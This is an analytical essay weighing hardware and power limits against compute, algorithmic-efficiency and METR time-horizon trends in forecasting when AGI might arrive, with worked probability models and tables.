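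DeepSeek's published figures allow a rough check of how fully its training run used the chips. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It used 2.66 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which is 17% of its top speed on 8-bit numbers and 35% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. Some of the apparent waste in the 17% figure therefore comes from using the 8-bit speed as the baseline, since 8-bit numbers don't suit every step of training.

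Other companies may have lower utilisation. The Information reports, citing someone who saw an internal memo, that utilisation at xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, was recently about 11%.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computing by five, but real systems don't get close to 100%. Raising it to 40% would double useful computing. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a fivefold gain would postpone a hardware limit by one year, and a doubling by about five months.

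How much of this developers can gain depends on why utilisation is low. Programmers can fix poor software, sometimes very quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes programmers raising the output of an AMD chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro from 20 tokens a second to about 2,200 in 26 days. The starting point was exceptionally bad, so they can't repeat an improvement of that size. But if arithmetic circuits are idle because memory can't supply data fast enough, as often happens in inference, low utilisation supports Dettmers' view that such extra arithmetic is "useless".

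Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers, which would roughly double a chip's top speed compared with 8-bit training. Dettmers regards this as the last large gain of its kind, whereas Fu emphasises that most developers haven't yet used 4-bit numbers in training.

Finally, Fu calls models a lagging indicator of hardware progress. The models available in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and the effect of clusters with more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs was not yet visible. If he is right, models should have kept improving in 2026 even if chips had stopped improving the year before. Models did keep improving, but better training methods could have had the same effect. The lag would also hide a real end to chip progress for a year or two.

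Fu and Dettmers discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), a January episode of The MAD Podcast. They agreed that AI agents were already useful, and Dettmers told listeners to "use agents or be left behind". Much of their dispute is about how far AI can improve over the next few years. Fu gives good reasons to doubt that hardware will stop progress by 2027, but unused chip capacity doesn't show that AGI will arrive.

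### What did the right and wrong warnings have in common?

Both the right and the wrong warnings usually began with a real physical obstacle. Insulating layers were approaching a few atoms thick in 1999, leakage was getting worse in 2001, and Dettmers's boundaries exist. Knowing that an obstacle was real therefore didn't show whether progress would stop.

Gelsinger warned about the heat from each square millimetre of a chip, which engineers could measure on every new chip. He said what would happen if the trend continued, which left open the possibility that designers would change course. He was right about that way of building processors, and his warning didn't depend on computing as a whole coming to a stop.

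The failed warnings often assumed that engineers had no substitute for the technology that was reaching its limit. Manufacturers found new materials when the old insulation became too thin, programmers turned to parallel processing when clock speeds stopped rising, and AI developers bought more chips when single chips improved too slowly. In 2020, Dettmers knew about most of the possible substitutes, including wafer-scale processors and mixtures of experts, but he underestimated how much they and larger clusters would add.

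Forecasters who assume that a substitute will always appear can also be wrong. After more than 20 years, nobody has found a way to make ordinary processors run at 100 GHz. Substitutes also have costs and limits. Connecting more chips has made up for slower improvement in individual chips, but it needs more electricity, memory and money every year.

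## How should physical limits and trends be weighed against each other?

A trend shows how fast something is growing, and a limit caps how large one of its inputs can get, so a forecaster can accept both. If training runs grow fivefold a year but can't exceed 1,000 times today's compute, they will reach the cap in a little over four years. The trend and the limit lead to different forecasts about AGI only if AGI needs more than 1,000 times today's compute.

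### Why a smooth trend doesn't rule out a ceiling

Growth towards a distant ceiling follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which at first looks like unlimited growth. The table shows how late the two diverge for a hypothetical time horizon, measured in hours, that starts at one and initially doubles every four months.

| Time elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
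| 12 months | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 months | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 32 months | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 44 months | 2,048 | 1,700 | 672 |
| 56 months | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |

An S-curve stops getting steeper halfway to its ceiling, and even there it is only a factor of two below the exponential it first followed. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, and with measurements that uncertain, we could not distinguish the two curves even after 32 months. A good exponential fit is therefore no evidence against a ceiling well above the data.

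The ceiling may also make little difference if it is well above the horizon AGI requires. If AGI required a horizon of 2,000 hours, a ceiling of 10,000 hours would delay it by a little over a month, but a ceiling of 1,000 hours would prevent it.

People who fit an S-curve to early data can make the opposite mistake and predict that growth will stop too soon. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that such curves tend to predict poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. So an S-curve that seems to be bending today is weak evidence that growth is about to stop.

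Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the last of them from November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had been slowing since then. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the horizons themselves, which gives the few longest ones most of the influence, whereas METR fits their logarithms, which gives every doubling equal weight. They acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, and that the data alone could not rule out either curve.

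An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection point with a horizon of about three hours, so the fitted ceiling can't have been much above six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, reached 12 hours. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about such forecasts, ranks this one first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". The 12-hour result is strong evidence against a ceiling of six hours, but not against one of 1,000 hours.

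Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's overall ability is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each of which follows an S-curve. When one levels off, growth in the other can keep overall ability rising. Exponential progress then lasts as long as researchers keep finding new technologies to add. The airspeed record followed this pattern through propellers and several kinds of jet engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for a successor.

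This second model predicted horizons close to METR's trend until July 2026 and a plateau soon afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week in September suggests that the plateau hasn't begun. But the model's supporters could reply that researchers had made another breakthrough, which the model allows. Unless they say what would count as a breakthrough, the model is harder to refute than the simple curve.

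### Combining a trend with a limit

Growth data can't show how much compute AGI needs, but a forecaster can spread probability over a range. Suppose AGI needs between 10 and a million times the compute of today's largest training runs. That range runs from 1 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and we can assume the requirement is equally likely to fall within each one. Suppose also that a limit caps training runs at 1,000 times today's compute, or 3 orders of magnitude. This is somewhat more than the factor of 400 between the largest runs of 2025 and the 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

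Two of the five orders of magnitude in the range lie below the limit, so there is a 40% chance that computing meets the requirement without reaching the limit first. At 0.7 orders a year, or fivefold growth, computing reaches the limit after 4.3 years. The outcome in the other 60% of cases depends on whether growth then stops for good or slows to, say, 0.15 orders a year, about 1.4-fold.

| Compute AGI needs (orders above today) | Years if growth never slows | Years if growth slows at the limit | Years if growth stops at the limit |
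|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 11.0 | Never |
| 5 | 7.1 | 17.6 | Never |
| 6 | 8.6 | 24.3 | Never |

A slowdown delays the late dates far more than the median. The median requirement is 3.5 orders of magnitude, and the slowdown moves its date from 5 years away to 7.6. The date by which AGI has a 90% chance of having arrived moves from 7.9 years away to 21.

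The 40% figure depends heavily on both invented ranges. The next table shows how the chance of meeting the requirement before the limit is reached changes with each range.

| Range for the requirement | Limit at 2 orders | Limit at 3 orders | Limit at 4 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 orders | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 to 6 orders | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 to 12 orders | 9% | 18% | 27% |

Engineers can narrow down the limit on compute by studying chips and power stations. Nobody has a comparable way to narrow down how much compute AGI requires, although that matters just as much. The model also assumes that enough compute would produce AGI. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI needs an idea that no amount of compute can replace should multiply each of the model's percentages by 0.7, which lowers 40% to 28%.

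A reader unsure how firm the limit is can average over the possibilities, giving, for example, a 30% chance that engineers find a way around it and growth never slows, a 60% chance that growth slows, and a 10% chance that growth stops.

| What happens at the limit | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth never slows | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Growth slows | 42% | 57% | 87% |
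| Growth stops | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Weighted average | 44% | 68% | 86% |

In this example, people who disagree completely about the limit still give similar chances of AGI within five years, because computing reaches the limit only near the end of that period. But their ten-year forecasts range from 40% to 100%, so the limit should have more weight in longer-term forecasts.

### Can better algorithms get round a limit on computing?

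Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. A shortage of chips or power doesn't directly stop this work, so better algorithms can partly replace hardware. If methods become three times as efficient every year, the compute requirement falls by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. By the time hardware reaches the limit, the requirement has fallen by about two orders, and developers can meet any requirement that would take up to 5 orders of magnitude more compute with today's methods. The chance of meeting the requirement before the limit rises from 40% to 81%.

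Estimates of how fast efficiency is improving disagree. An earlier estimate put the total gain at 22,000-fold in about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found only about 3,360-fold for large training runs, and perhaps 20-fold for very small ones of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar estimated ability and found that the compute needed to reach that ability fell between 2-fold and 400-fold a year. The median was about tenfold, though the paper calls its method "quite unreliable". The table puts each estimate into the model, treating the decade-long totals as steady growth over ten years.

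| Efficiency gain | Gain per year | Chance of meeting the requirement before the limit | Years until AGI if it needs 6 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 24.3 |
| 20-fold in ten years | 1.3-fold | 51% | 13.0 |
| 3,360-fold in ten years | 2.3-fold | 70% | 7.2 |
| 22,000-fold in ten years | 2.7-fold | 77% | 6.2 |
| Threefold a year | 3-fold | 81% | 5.8 |
| Tenfold a year | 10-fold | 100% | 3.5 |

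Even the lower estimate for large runs therefore weakens the limit a great deal, provided the gains continue. One reason to doubt that they will is that most of the past gain came from a single change. According to the figures in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer improved efficiency about 350-fold at the scale of 2023, and all other changes together improved it about tenfold. Extending the past rate assumes another change as important as the transformer.

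Progress in algorithms may also depend on growth in hardware. Some improvements help only in large training runs, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose threefold yearly gains in algorithms slow in the same proportion as hardware does at the limit, from 0.48 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year. A requirement of 6 orders of magnitude would then take 8.1 years to meet instead of 5.8.

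Gains in algorithmic efficiency should be added only to forecasts based on compute. METR's time horizons already reflect better algorithms, so adding these gains to an extrapolation of the horizon trend would count the same progress twice.

### Inside and outside views

Estimating the requirement, the limit and the growth rates is an inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of the details and looking at what usually happened in similar cases, called the reference class. Inside views of AI vary widely. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

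*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends an outside view called Lindy's law for anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend. On this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning is that we are unlikely to be looking at the trend just before it ends. If our moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life, the chance that a trend already *a* years old ends within another *s* years is

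*s* / (*a* + *s*)

The post dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years ago, so the chance that the era ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

This figure depends on when the trend started. METR's data show faster growth since 2024, and the chance is 50% for a two-year-old trend but 13% for one that began with AlexNet in 2012. The rule provides no way to choose the right starting date.

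Choosing a reference class is harder still. The post cites United Nations projections that repeatedly predicted falling birth rates would level off, and forecasts that repeatedly predicted the growth of solar power would stop. In that class, people who predict the end of a trend are usually wrong. But a critic could instead cite processor clock speeds and the airspeed record, which did stop rising. Estimating how often steady trends bend within a few years would require a list of trends chosen without regard to how they ended. AGI forecasts whose dates have passed form another class, and all of them have failed.

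An outside view is still useful as a starting point. If a reader starts with the 22% chance that the trend will end within two years, and a memory shortage this severe is twice as likely if the trend is about to end as if it is not, Bayes' theorem raises the chance to 36%. To be 90% sure, the reader would need evidence about 30 times as likely if the trend were about to end as if it were not, and the S-curve fits are much weaker evidence than that.

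### AGI by about 2030, or a slowdown?

According to a popular argument, either AGI will arrive by about 2030 or progress will slow sharply. In one 2025 version, AI chips are projected to use over 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take about 40%. The argument also covers staff. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and companies can't multiply their research staff tenfold many more times before they run out of qualified candidates. The resulting forecast was that the drivers of progress would slow between 2028 and 2032 unless AI had become good enough to help overcome the shortages.

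The combined model supports part of this argument. Once computing has passed the first order of magnitude, growth of 0.7 orders a year covers 14% of the five-order range annually, so each year before the limit has a 14% chance of bringing AGI, as estimated today. After the limit, the chance falls to 3% a year. Such a year before the limit is therefore nearly five times as likely to bring AGI as a year after it. This ratio depends only on the two growth rates, not on the width of the range.

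The chance that AGI arrives before the limit, however, depends on the range. If the requirement could be anywhere from 1 to 12 orders of magnitude, the yearly chance falls from about 6% to about 1%, and AGI most likely comes after the limit or not at all. The argument is therefore better support for the claim that the next few years are unusually important than for the claim that AGI is likely by 2030. Its author thought the two outcomes about equally likely but said the estimate could vary between 30% and 80% depending on the day.

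If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year after hardware progress slows, the yearly chance of AGI falls only from 24% before 2030 to 13% after. The argument that the chance drops sharply after 2030 therefore requires algorithmic progress to slow along with hardware.

The argument is testable if its supporters define what counts as a slowdown. The argument would fail if there were no AGI by the end of 2032 and the largest training runs were still growing fivefold a year. But almost nothing could refute it if any disappointing year counted as a slowdown.

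### Slowing from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow sooner, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026). He reasons that developers can increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matches the compute for the earlier stage of training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. If they increase it tenfold a year, they will have made both increases in two years. He also thinks benchmark scores have become a poorer guide to abilities that nobody benchmarks.

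Ord does not expect scaling to stop, but he suggests that it may matter about half as much as before. He allows that new methods could start another period of growth. He also expected progress to slow a little in 2026. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before is only mild evidence against this, because he had said the change might be small.

Ord's forecast for 2027 may be hard to test. He warns that time horizons could keep rising partly because testers let models use more compute on each task. If that happened, a continuing trend on METR's chart would not refute his forecast. A fairer test would fix the cost per task and include work that developers don't specifically train for. If models improved as fast on that test in 2027 as in 2025, his forecast would have been wrong.

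*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress will be immense even without new ways of scaling. If efficiency triples and hardware improves 1.4-fold each year, the combined gain is tenfold every 1.6 years, or 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, even if investment stops growing as a share of the economy. But training compute currently grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, which together make 1.18 orders of magnitude, so the reply describes progress at about half the present rate. Ord could accept that figure and call it appreciable slowing. The disagreement is more about whether to compare future growth with today's pace or with no growth at all.

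### Can substitutes or AI research outrun the limits?

People who expect short timelines often argue that engineers will replace any technology that reaches its limit. The history of hardware warnings supports them, but it doesn't show how much the next substitute will raise the limit. In the combined model, a substitute that raises it tenfold increases the chance of meeting the requirement before reaching the limit from 40% to 60%. Anyone who relies on substitutes should therefore name them and estimate how much they would raise the limit.

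A stronger version of the argument is that AI will find the substitutes itself by speeding up research. In the model, hardware and algorithms together add 1.18 orders of magnitude a year before the limit if algorithmic efficiency triples annually. After the limit, hardware adds only 0.15, so to maintain the old pace AI would have to raise the contribution from algorithms to 1.03 a year, slightly more than twice its earlier rate.

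METR's estimate for Anthropic was also about a factor of two, so the required speed-up is plausible. But the estimate covers overall progress at a company whose supply of chips was still growing. Researchers with a fixed supply would have to wait longer to test the extra ideas AI gave them.

Suppose experiments take up half the time in a research project and AI makes the rest ten times as fast. The project finishes only 1.8 times as fast, because the experiments take as long as ever. If algorithms improved 1.8 times as fast, total progress after the limit would still be about 86% of its old pace, or less if the shortage of chips slowed experiments.

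So AI research could offset a supply limit, at least for a while. To tell whether it is, observers should track how efficiently companies train models of a given ability while their computing stays the same. Faster coding wouldn't be enough evidence, since the extra code might not lead to better algorithms. Tracking training efficiency would also help settle the dispute over the 2030 argument.

### What should give an argument weight?

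The more an argument should change someone's probability for AGI, the more weight it deserves. The kind of limit matters most when the claim is that AGI will never arrive. In the model, the chance of AGI stays at 40% indefinitely only if growth stops for good. A limit that only slows growth, as engineering and supply limits usually do, moves much of the probability to later years.

Physical limits should carry less weight when known substitutes exist. A limit argument that leaves out algorithmic efficiency may understate by about half the chance of meeting the requirement, giving 40% instead of 81%. But a trend argument that relies on unknown substitutes deserves less confidence than one that only needs current growth to continue.

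Extrapolations also become less reliable the further they go, because numerical errors grow and because important abilities may be missing from the original trends. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives an example. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, so someone who extended its trends would have missed all the abilities that stood out nine years later.

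The linking assumption is often the weakest part. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

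Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result concerns what that growth means. If two tenfold increases within the data can represent different amounts of progress, nobody should assume that the next will be as easy as the last, particularly where METR has few tasks.

An argument that names a date and a measurement deserves more attention than one that doesn't, because people can find out whether it was wrong. Ge and colleagues' simple curve failed publicly within weeks. Readers learned more from that than from the slogan that all exponentials eventually level off, which doesn't say when and can't be refuted.

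### Applying the criteria

One forecaster might argue from trends that AI will be able to do software tasks lasting a working year by the spring of 2028, and that this will amount to AGI. This forecast starts from a 40-hour task horizon in September 2026, assuming it doubles every 3.6 months. Another forecaster might argue from physical limits that shortages of power, memory and chips will keep training runs below 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP until the end of 2030, and that AGI won't arrive before then.

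| Criterion | Trend argument | Limit argument |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of limit | Assumes that none slows growth before 2028 | Supply limit, which rises as companies build |
| Substitutes | Needs improvements to keep coming at the recent rate | Leaves out better algorithms |
| Distance | 50 times the latest horizon, from about seven years of data | 400 times the largest known run, from data on power and factories |
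| Linking assumption | A one-year horizon amounts to AGI | AGI needs more than 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
| Date and measurement | Spring 2028, if METR has long enough tasks | End of 2030, if developers publish their compute |

Both arguments deserve much more weight as forecasts of horizons or compute than as forecasts of AGI, because the assumptions linking those measures to AGI have little support. The trend argument has the earlier deadline, but its measurements run out sooner. A one-year horizon is so much longer than METR's tasks that the spring 2028 date needs a margin of a year or more, even if the trend continues.

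The argument from physical limits rests on firmer measurements, since analysts can count power stations and memory factories years before they open. It is good evidence that training compute can't grow fivefold a year far into the 2030s, but poor evidence that AGI won't arrive by 2030, since better algorithms could reduce the compute AGI needs before then.

The two arguments may not conflict. At fivefold growth, training runs would reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in early 2029, about a year after the fast trend reaches a one-year horizon. If horizons double every 196 days, the average since 2019, they reach one year in the autumn of 2029, so the limit could delay them. The trend should therefore dominate forecasts for the next two years, and the limit should get steadily more weight in forecasts for 2029 and later.
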